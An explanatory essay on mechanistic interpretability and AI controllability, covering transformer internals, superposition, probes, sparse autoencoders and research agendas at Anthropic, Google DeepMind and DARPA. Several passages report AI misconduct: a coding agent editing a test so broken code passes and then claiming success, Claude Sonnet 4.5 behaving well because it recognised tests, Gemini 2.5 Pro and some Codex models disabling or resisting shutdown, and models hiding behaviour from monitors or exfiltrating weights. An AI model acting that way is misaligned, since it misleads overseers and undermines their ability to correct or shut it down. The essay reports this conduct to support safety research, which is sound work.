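# Mechanistic interpretability and controllability: understanding and controlling powerful AI models, and the relation to security work

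## What do interpretability, controllability, guardrails and security mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Controllability is the degree to which operators can make a model behave as intended and keep it behaving that way. Both mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers also give these models guardrails, which refuse, filter or block harmful requests, outputs or actions, and protect them with conventional computer security. The four overlap in practice, and company documents often treat them together, but each acts on a different part of the system. Telling them apart requires some idea of what a model consists of and where its behaviour comes from.

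### Training and weights

An ordinary program does what it does because a programmer wrote the instructions. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed that option. He contrasts this with AI systems, which his colleague Chris Olah describes as "grown more than they are built".

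A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations containing billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Developers choose the form of the sequence, the training data and the rule for adjusting the weights. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of a text. The training program compares the prediction with the text's real continuation, calculates how a small change in each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. After a huge number of repetitions, the predictions become good. Further training adjusts the same weights to make the model better at giving helpful answers or completing tasks.

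Nobody writes down the procedure by which the finished network translates a sentence or finds a bug. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". OpenAI acknowledges the same about its own models in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Developers can print out every weight and record every intermediate number, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but they lack an explanation of what those numbers do.

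### One sentence through a transformer

The transformer is the network design behind today's language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how one of these models processed a short prompt. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

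The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. These lists are the first activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a particular input. The model uses the same weights for every prompt but computes new activations each time.

The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two stages. First, attention moves information between positions in the text. The position of the last word, "is", produces a query, and every position up to and including it produces a key. How closely each key matches the query determines how much information the last position takes from that key's position. Then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. It multiplies them by weights, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as the common ReLU, which turns negative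 numbers into zero), and multiplies the results by more weights. The numbers in the middle of this operation are the network's neurons.

Both stages add their result to what was there before. If h stands for the activations after a given layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, then for layer ℓ

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can examine how much any one component contributed to it, and Barez and colleagues give this as one reason transformers suit mechanistic study. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the high-scoring tokens, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

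Lindsey and colleagues investigated whether the model had worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised a link between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin". They found evidence of both. Internal signals for Dallas strengthened signals for Texas, which combined with signals for naming a capital to favour "Austin". The Dallas signals also favoured "Austin" more directly. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas signals, the Texas signals weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas signals with signals for California, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

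The swap is the most persuasive part because the researchers performed it on the original model. They had traced the path on a simplified replacement, which takes the original's attention patterns as given and reproduces the rest imperfectly. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Features, directions and superposition

The signal for Texas is an example of a feature, a property of the input or task that the model represents internally. According to Barez and colleagues, to count as a feature, an internal pattern should predict the presence of the concept, and changing the pattern should change the related behaviour, so a correlation alone is not enough.

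Features are often directions. A thousand activations at one position define a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a feature can be an arrow in that space. The dot product of the activations and the arrow measures how strongly the feature is present. It is computed by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. On this view, the activations are approximately a sum of arrows, each scaled by the strength of its feature. There are exceptions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of the days of the week, which a model may store together in a shared subspace that preserves their cyclic order.

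Some features have a neuron to themselves, but most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A network could do this because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

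The smallest instructive case has three features in two dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, place three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of each pair is −1/2. Activating feature 1 at strength 1 therefore gives a reading of 1 for feature 1 and a false reading of −1/2 for each of the others. A ReLU removes the false readings, since they are negative. Whether it recovers the truth depends on how many features are active together, as a little arithmetic shows:

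| Actual strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | Raw readings | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the recovery is exact. Two equally active features are each recovered at half strength, and a weak feature beside a strong one disappears. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the activations are the same as when no feature is active, so no method of reading them can distinguish the two cases. The overlap also affects interventions, because pushing the activations one unit along arrow 2 raises the raw reading of feature 2 by 1 and lowers those of features 1 and 3 by 1/2 each.

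Training produces such an arrangement because most features are absent most of the time, so collisions are rare. Suppose a network has one dimension for two independent features, each present with probability p. If it stores one feature and ignores the other, the average squared error is p. If it stores them in opposite directions, a ReLU readout is wrong only when both are present, and the average squared error is 2p². For p = 5%, the errors are 0.05 and 0.005, so sharing the dimension reduces the error tenfold. A linear readout of the shared dimension does much worse, and Shi and colleagues show that it never explains more than half of the variation in either feature. They therefore warn that a feature may still be in the activations even if a linear probe (a small classifier that reads a property from the activations) scores badly.

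In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) watched the arrangement emerge in training. They gave very small networks five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced as a pentagon. Features that occurred together tended to end up at right angles, while features that excluded each other tended to point in opposite directions. *Spectral Superposition* gives an example with rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails stored in three dimensions. The three hand signs interfere with one another, as do the two sides of the coin, but the hand signs and the coin do not interfere with each other.

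How far this carries over to large models is uncertain. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Neurons with several meanings do exist, but they do not prove superposition. If two features at right angles each have their own neuron, rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features still do not overlap. Barez and colleagues therefore still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The hypothesis has nonetheless shaped much of the field, including the sparse autoencoder, a tool meant to express tangled activations as a combination of a few separate features.

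### What each line of work acts on

Suppose a software company uses a coding agent, a language model with tools that let it read and edit a code repository, run commands on a machine and reach the internet. An engineer asks it to repair a function that fails an automated test. The agent rewrites the test so that the broken function passes, and reports success.

Interpretability researchers study the computation behind that edit. They might ask whether the activations represented the change as a repair or as a way of getting the test to pass, and whether the agent would have edited the function instead if someone had suppressed that representation. The log of the agent's commands and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting, can't answer these questions because both are outputs. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals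 and supports causal claims by intervening on them.

The engineer may care less about the mechanism than about getting the function repaired. Controllability concerns whether the agent does what the operator intends. For example, it includes how often the agent obeys an instruction to leave the tests alone, and whether it still obeys after several hundred commands. If it does not, the operator can reword the instruction, the developer can train the model further, or researchers can try steering, which alters the activations while the model runs. Some of these remedies need no understanding of the model's internals. Conversely, finding a mechanism and confirming it by experiment does not automatically make the behaviour controllable. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism may be only one of several that produce the behaviour, and that an intervention that works on one model or task can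 fail on another.

Guardrails act on requests, outputs and actions. Suppose a user tells the same agent to find a way into a competitor's server. The model may have been trained to refuse, and a separate classifier may stop the request before the model sees it. Another filter can catch a password in code the agent is about to publish, and a rule can block any command that deletes a database until a person approves it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, lists refusal training, monitoring and restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users as such safeguards. Monitors can also use the model's internal activations, which makes interpretability part of the guardrail.

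Finally, security covers the weights, machines, networks and permissions. The company can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it a key to only one repository, and let it connect only to a library of software packages. Limiting what a running model can reach in this way is called containment. The developer's separate security task is to protect the files that hold the weights. Shah and colleagues want few people to be able to access those files on their own authority, and propose that engineers normally work through interfaces that the developer can harden against attack.

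The same event can look like a success to one group and a failure to another. If the agent tries to send the company's code to an unknown website and only a network rule stops it, security has worked. But the operator has lost control of what the agent attempts, and nobody has learned why it tried.

### Misuse, misalignment and theft

The four lines of work address different dangers. Shah and colleagues sort these dangers partly by who has the bad intent. In misuse, the user instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, as in the request to break into a competitor's server. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly does something harmful that the developer did not intend. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include even biases that a model has merely absorbed in training. They treat mistakes as a separate category, such as when an agent deletes a directory without realising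 that the directory holds the only copy of some records, and they expect ordinary testing to reduce them.

The distinction affects which defence helps. A refusal protects against a malicious user only if the model or a filter recognises that the request is harmful. Screening requests does little against misalignment, because the request itself may be harmless, like the engineer's request to repair a function. The developer can try to train the model better and also plan for the possibility that the training failed. "AI control" is also the name of a research field that takes the second approach, aiming for safety even if the model is untrustworthy.

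Amodei partly blames both problems on the models' opacity. Developers cannot predict misaligned behaviour from weights they do not understand. They learn of a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, only after someone has made it work.

Theft of weights depends much less on opacity, because neither the thief nor the developer needs to understand the weights to run the model or secure it. Shah and colleagues discuss theft as a route to misuse, but it also undermines other safeguards. Filters, monitors and user checks run on the developer's servers, so a stolen copy runs without them. The refusals that the model learned in training remain in the stolen weights, but the thief can retrain the model to remove them. Shah and colleagues also raise the possibility that these dangers combine, with a misaligned model recruiting a malicious outsider to help it smuggle out its own weights.

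## What is understanding a model's internals meant to let us control?

Researchers may study a model's internals to detect a problem, explain its cause, change the model's behaviour, or gain assurance about how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. Essays and funding programmes often mention these goals together, but a method can achieve one and fail at the others. Barez and colleagues ask in their survey whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and the answer may depend on the goal.

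### Four aims and how to test them

Take the coding agent that rewrote a failing test and then reported success. Each aim raises a different question about it:

| Aim | Question about the agent | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is it cheating in this run? | On new runs where the truth is known, the method catches most cheating, rarely accuses honest repairs, and beats simpler methods such as reading the chain of thought |
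| Explanation | Why did it edit the test? | The explanation predicts what happens when someone alters the supposed cause, and the prediction comes true |
| Change | Can the developer stop it? | The agent stops editing tests, and its other work does not suffer |
| Assurance | Will it behave on a kind of task that nobody has tried? | Researchers predict its behaviour under new conditions in advance, and the predictions hold even under conditions chosen to break them |

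A probe can learn to tell an agent's dishonest runs from its honest ones without showing what causes the dishonesty. It may respond to a plan to cheat, or only to a sign that the task is hard, which happens to accompany cheating. A sign of difficulty can still serve as an alarm as long as it keeps occurring with cheating, but suppressing it would not make the agent honest.

Knowing what causes a behaviour may not be enough to change it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a project in which every training example contained a misleading cue. The researchers knew what the model would wrongly learn and where it would learn it, but under the task's rules they could not alter the data. Several methods failed before the researchers succeeded by removing the activation directions for the unwanted concept during training.

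Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without understanding much of what happens inside it. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in activation space that represented being evaluated. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind concedes that the researchers had a "highly incomplete understanding" of what was happening inside the model. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not bring out the misbehaviour. The subtraction itself might also have made the model misbehave, which Google DeepMind's team doubts but considers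 important to rule out.

Assurance is harder still, because a fix that always works on one model may not always work on another. The same team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The chain of thought suggested that the model was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They explained and changed the behaviour without examining the model's activations. But when the research organisation Palisade tried the clarified instruction on other models, some Codex models, which specialise in coding, still occasionally resisted shutdown.

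Even for a single model, assurance requires evidence that nothing else inside it could produce the unwanted behaviour. This evidence is hard to get from ordinary experiments. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, an effect Google DeepMind's team calls self-repair, so an important component can appear to do little.

### Amodei's argument and the goal for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei argued that outward behaviour cannot settle whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model would behave well when observed. He compared relying on behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. He also argued that the debate about AI deception and power-seeking is so polarised because nobody can observe deceptive reasoning inside a model, which leaves people with only theoretical arguments. Some find these arguments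 compelling and others find them laughable, and he sympathised with both reactions.

He also thinks developers might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. They might also be able to set limits on a model's errors, which would let people use models in finance and other settings where a few mistakes can do serious harm. The law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, so they can be barred from using a model simply because its decisions can't be explained.

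His long-run aim is to use interpretability as a kind of brain scan, or "MRI for AI", with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power, and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. A developer would scan the model, correct the problems mostly through conventional training, and scan it again.

The scheme works only if the scan stays independent of training. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that developers withhold from training to check what a model has really learned. He advises companies to be very hesitant about training production models directly on interpretability results, because a model could learn to produce a clean scan. He also warns against consulting the scan too often during a training run, since each correction passes a little information about the test into the training. Shah and colleagues similarly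 note that training against a monitor could teach a system to hide bad behaviour.

Powerful AI may arrive before interpretability is reliable enough to diagnose it. Amodei would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, that is, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set a goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

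The goal is to detect problems, not to explain or fix them, and a method that detects most problems could still miss the worst one. Amodei's essay does not list the problems or specify a detection rate, so an outsider would find it hard to tell when Anthropic had met the goal. Anthropic had so far found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

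Some practical evidence comes from an exercise at Anthropic in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise is a fair test of detection because the organisers knew what the flaw was, but it only covered a flaw they had planted.

Amodei wants more researchers to join the field and governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. He opposes compulsory scans for now because nobody yet knows what a law should require. He also supports export controls on chips to China, arguing that democratic countries could spend part of a one- or two-year lead on interpretability. In a footnote, however, he is "quite skeptical" that even companies within democratic countries would slow down to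 address risk without compelling evidence of danger, and he considers interpretability the most likely source of that evidence. This weakens his argument for export controls, because the extra time for interpretability research would depend partly on that research already succeeding.

### Complete understanding or measurable tasks

Anthropic's goal does not specify how much of a model researchers need to understand. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the aim of understanding neural networks fully. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity. He compares the benefit of full understanding to that of using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a running program, instead of inserting print statements and guessing from the partial output. With a debugger, programmers notice wrong assumptions they did not know they were making.

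His other reason is assurance. Future AI will probably be very different from current models, and a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. If researchers know why a fix works, they have a better idea of which changes would break it.

Gao thinks the field can measure its progress. To check an explanation of a feature, researchers can use it to predict when the feature will be active, substitute the predicted activations for the real ones, and see whether the model performs as well as before. They can check a circuit (a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation) by disrupting everything outside it and seeing whether the behaviour remains. Gao reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use weaker ones. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve, but it also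 shows how far the field is from its goal.

Gao gives an example of progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple language behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500 channels. Their explanation left out the MLPs. Gao and his colleagues now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, because they did this partly by training new models designed to be easier to interpret, but Gao guesses that they can extend the technique to existing models. A next step would be an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. He admits that full understanding "might not even be possible".

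One commenter on Gao's essay thinks it is not, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it in mind. Looking up only the detail relevant to one question is not enough, because the person must also show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. If Gao would settle for answers that are only more reliable than today's, the commenter sees little reason to call the programme ambitious.

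Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has given up trying to reverse engineer models almost completely. According to Google DeepMind, progress had been disappointing, and most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, long chains of thought and many actions in complex environments. The team now wants each project to have a safety goal and a proxy task, which is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and uses elaborate ones only when those fail.

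The change came largely from the team's work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. The team made the autoencoders reproduce a model's activations more accurately, but could not say what a given level of accuracy was useful for. It learned more from practical tasks, though these can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would score perfectly on a benchmark of such admissions but fail to detect strategic deception.

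The team thinks a few legible structures drive most of a neural network's behaviour, though a long tail of messy rules of thumb also affects performance. It credits its successes to the legible part and accepts an incomplete understanding of the rest. In his introduction to a July 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin suggests, as a rough figure, that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps. That could be very useful for detection or for choosing where to intervene. It offers less assurance, because a rare and dangerous behaviour may depend on the part nobody understands.

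The team's work also includes using a model's internals without aiming to explain anything. The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not interpretability by the team's definitions, because the researchers used the internals mainly to control the model.

Some critics accuse the team of giving up. One commenter argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that asking researchers to justify their work by its likely impact within ten years steers them away from such discoveries. The team agrees that some of the field should follow its curiosity, but thinks too many researchers already do. It admits that it is hard to tell whether reverse engineering is overcrowded.

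A commenter on Gao's essay raises a more technical objection, based on the same problem as Amodei's test-set comparison. If developers use an interpretability signal to improve a model, they give the model an incentive to obscure that signal. The commenter expects a deeper understanding to withstand this better and to help developers correct a problem at its root. This is plausible, but no technique yet gives researchers a deep enough understanding of a frontier model to test it.

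The two programmes overlap more than their names suggest. Google DeepMind's team regards reverse engineering as one of several approaches that might work, and would welcome a complex method if it were shown to work. The programmes differ on whether partial understanding, tested on current models, will carry over to future systems.

### The sceptical case

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the whole approach is mistaken. They regard AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists study such systems by looking for regularities at a higher level. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

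Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out some of an advanced model's behaviour. The model's weights take up terabytes, while the explanation may have to fit into a paragraph, or about a kilobyte. If a paragraph captured the behaviour, a vastly smaller model could presumably do the same job. They expect the explanation to omit the edge cases, which are often where the dangers lie.

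This argument works better against complete understanding than against explaining one behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues could show how a model got from Dallas to Austin without accounting for the rest of its weights. But concluding that a model will never do something requires considering the rest, so the argument still largely applies to assurance. Google DeepMind's team partly concedes this by setting the messy rules of thumb aside.

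Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record, calling its returns "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a decision, lost credibility in 2020, when researchers set layers of a model to random values and found that the maps barely changed. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Those components explained the behaviour less well when the researchers slightly changed the task's format.

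*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay by a Stanford researcher, lists examples that refute the claim that interpretability has produced nothing useful. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of attributing a network's decisions to find a state-of-the-art image classifier, and later discoveries about language models inspired better designs for other networks. However, most of the examples made models more capable, so they provide little evidence about whether interpretability makes models safer.

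As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then amplifies or suppresses them. Hendrycks has a stake in the method because he has used it in his own research. The two note that models often keep much of their behaviour even when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that how the components are organised matters more than any one of them. They also argue that Amodei's MRI comparison counts against his own position, because a real MRI scan shows blood flow in regions of the brain and cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

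The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's recommendation well, because the researchers suppressed a broad pattern of activity without needing to identify a circuit. It therefore supports using internals for control, but gives little support to the idea that control requires a mechanistic explanation. Google DeepMind's team, which works in the field, reached much the same conclusion. Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and want to scale down resources for mechanistic work, although they do not ask researchers to stop.

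### How research programmes divide the work

Google DeepMind's safety plan, published a month before the sceptics' essay, gives interpretability a supporting role. Shah and colleagues call it an "enabler" that can strengthen both the training of a well-behaved model and the safeguards that limit harm if the training fails. They also count safer designs and methods for estimating a model's uncertainty as enablers. They find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they can't make everything wait for complete reverse engineering. They therefore favour measures that developers can quickly add to existing training methods.

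The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 puts interpretability, control and robustness under one heading. According to Breaking Defense, the plan states that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a specific output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The plan calls for a technology programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. According to the policy institute IAPS, it also calls for the forthcoming national strategy for AI research to include the three subjects.

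The programme now exists as AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on AI testing and standards. DARPA published its guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), after a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The programme will fund fast university-led projects and give researchers access to large-scale computing and frontier models. Its premise is that private companies neglect problems specific to national security because solving them brings no immediate profit.

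DARPA defines both interpretability and "AI control" broadly. Its definition of interpretability includes tracing the cause of a failure after a long series of interactions without access to the model's internals. It uses "AI control" for techniques for building systems that reliably execute human intent, which is closer to controllability than to the research field that plans for untrustworthy models. The term also covers secure isolated environments for agents and records of where each part of an AI system came from, both of which are largely security work.

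The challenges cover all four aims, though not in four separate groups. DARPA observes that many current methods show only correlations, and asks for ways to establish which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress. When a monitor detects that an agent has deviated from its instructions, interpretability tools should provide testable hypotheses about where the deviation originated. Control researchers should then find ways to correct the agent while it runs, possibly by steering its activations or withdrawing its tools. For assurance, DARPA wants evaluations that credibly predict an agent's performance in the field, and would combine them with evidence from interpretability, monitoring and containment.

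The programme has revised this list. The first round had 15 challenges in three areas: interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, which means resistance to deliberate attack. For the second round, GovSignals, which hosts the programme's online research forum, lists nine challenges in four areas. The new area, AI assurance, includes verifying scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, a problem DARPA had placed under interpretability. The control area now includes a challenge about AI systems that carry out research and experiments autonomously.

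DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its initial request for information for AI Forge. In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* showed 129 participating institutions, but no active projects or published outcomes. The first round of applications has closed, and the organisers plan to publish the next schedule on 23 October.

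## How are a model's internal states read?

The linear probe is the simplest way to read a model's activations, and DARPA's complaint that many interpretability methods show only correlations applies most clearly to it. A probe tests for one property of the activations. Sparse autoencoders are meant to list everything a layer represents, and circuit tracing is meant to show how one representation leads to another. Other methods translate activations into words.

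### Linear probes

To build a probe for harmful intent, researchers collect requests that they have already labelled as harmful or harmless. They run the model on each one and record the activations h at a chosen layer. They then fit a list of weights w and a single number b so that

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

comes out close to 1 for the harmful requests and close to 0 for the others. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as a probability. The model's own weights do not change.

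Suppose there are only two activations, with w = (1.5, −0.5), b = −1 and h = (2, 1). The dot product is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Adding b gives 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe gives an 82% probability that the request is harmful. A real model has thousands of activations at each position, but the calculation is the same and takes very little compute.

According to Barez and colleagues, this kind of research flourished between 2016 and 2019. Researchers tested whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations, and catalogued the many kinds of information they found. Barez and colleagues also warn that researchers must consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information.

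A probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the information. Suppose that in the example above, the later layers use only the second activation. Setting the first activation to zero then lowers the probe's result from 0.82 to 0.18 but leaves the model's answer unchanged. A probe can therefore be accurate even though the activation it weights most heavily has no effect on the model's behaviour. The information in that activation might be a by-product of some other computation.

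A large nonlinear probe might also compute a property from other information in the activations, even if the model never computes that property itself. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, and sometimes retrain the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it predicts those nearly as well as the real labels, researchers can infer little about the model from its success on the real ones.

Causal evidence requires an intervention. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of practical interpretability methods, define the causal effect of an internal component o as

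ΔF = F(with o replaced by õ) − F(with o unchanged)

where F is some output of interest, such as the score of a particular next token. In ablation, researchers set the component to zero. In patching, they replace it with the value it had on a different prompt. If ΔF is large, the component matters to that output.

Intervening on components takes much more computation than reading activations, because testing each component requires another run of the model. Researchers therefore often use gradients, the sensitivities also used in training, to estimate which components are worth testing. Zhang and colleagues describe using probes similarly, to rank candidates for a later causal test. Interventions can also mislead. Setting a component to zero may put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, which is one reason to patch in real activations from another prompt.

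### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary of features from unlabelled activations. In the standard form that Zhang and colleagues give, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

a = ReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations at one layer. The encoder turns it into a much longer list, a, in which most entries should be zero. Many researchers call these entries latents, because it is uncertain whether they match the model's real features. Each latent has its own arrow in activation space, stored as a row of W_dec. The decoder scales each arrow by the strength of its latent and adds them up to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises the loss

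L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths of all the latents, multiplied by λ, which sets how heavily training penalises their use. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use a little of every latent for every input, and nobody could give any of them a clear meaning.

A dictionary can have the right arrow for every feature and still give the wrong strengths. Suppose the encoder and decoder both use the three overlapping arrows described earlier, which are 120 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the latents are (1, 0, 0), the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is λ. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the latents are (1/2, 1/2, 0). The reconstruction then points the right way but is half as long as it should be, so the loss is 0.25 + λ.

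The penalty also distorts a feature that is active alone. If its true strength is 1 and the latent has strength a, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's strength is 0.9. Some newer designs reduce this effect by penalising the number of active latents instead of their total strength.

Some latents are dead, meaning they are zero on every input. A ReLU passes no training signal back through a latent that is always off, so ordinary training can't revive it. Latents can also split when the autoencoder is made larger. A small autoencoder might have one latent for mathematics, while a larger one has separate latents for algebra, geometry and statistics but none for mathematics as a whole. Neither set of latents is obviously wrong, and researchers have no rule for choosing the right level of detail.

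Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the model represents the word "snake" as the sum of two arrows of length 1 at right angles, one for "begins with S" and one for everything else about snakes. An autoencoder that uses a separate latent for each arrow incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing along the diagonal can reconstruct the same activations with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the diagonal latent, and the "begins with S" latent stays at zero for "snake". Someone who checked the "begins with S" latent on a few dozen other words might miss such exceptions and conclude that it tracks the first letter perfectly.

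Barez and colleagues also list duplicated features and instability among the problems. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights can learn partly different dictionaries. If the latents were the model's own features, both runs should find the same ones. Leask, Isaac Bloom and colleagues (2025) state the sceptical conclusion in their title, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

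Nobody has a list of a large model's true features to compare a dictionary with, so researchers judge autoencoders indirectly. They measure how well the reconstruction x̂ matches the input x, or how easily the latents can be explained. For the second measure, a language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes an explanation of the latent. It then uses the explanation to predict how active the latent will be on other passages, and the researchers compare these predictions with the latent's actual activations.

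An autoencoder could score well on both measures and still be nearly useless. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, imagine one in which almost every latent responds to one specific pair of words, while a small group of unintelligible latents does all the reconstruction. The average latent would be easy to explain, so they recommend giving more weight to latents that are active more often. The unintelligible latents would then lower the score.

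### Do sparse autoencoders help with a practical task?

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a more direct test, in which they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. They expected autoencoders to do well because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns than one that can use every activation.

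The probes read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about nine billion weights. The training set had 4,046 examples, made from a standard collection of harmful requests and another of harmless ones, and the validation set had 1,014 similar examples. A further 3,850 examples came from different datasets and included types of jailbreak absent from the training set. Some examples only looked harmful, such as a user quoting a dangerous request but asking for synonyms of its key words.

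The ordinary linear probe scored a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one with probability 1.0 on the training and validation sets and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. Guessing would give a probability of 0.5.

Probes based on a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes based on about 20 latents fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

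Part of the problem was that the autoencoders lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test examples but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. With the further-trained autoencoder, the score on the unfamiliar examples still fell by 0.039. An autoencoder with a small reconstruction error can therefore still lose information that a safety task needs.

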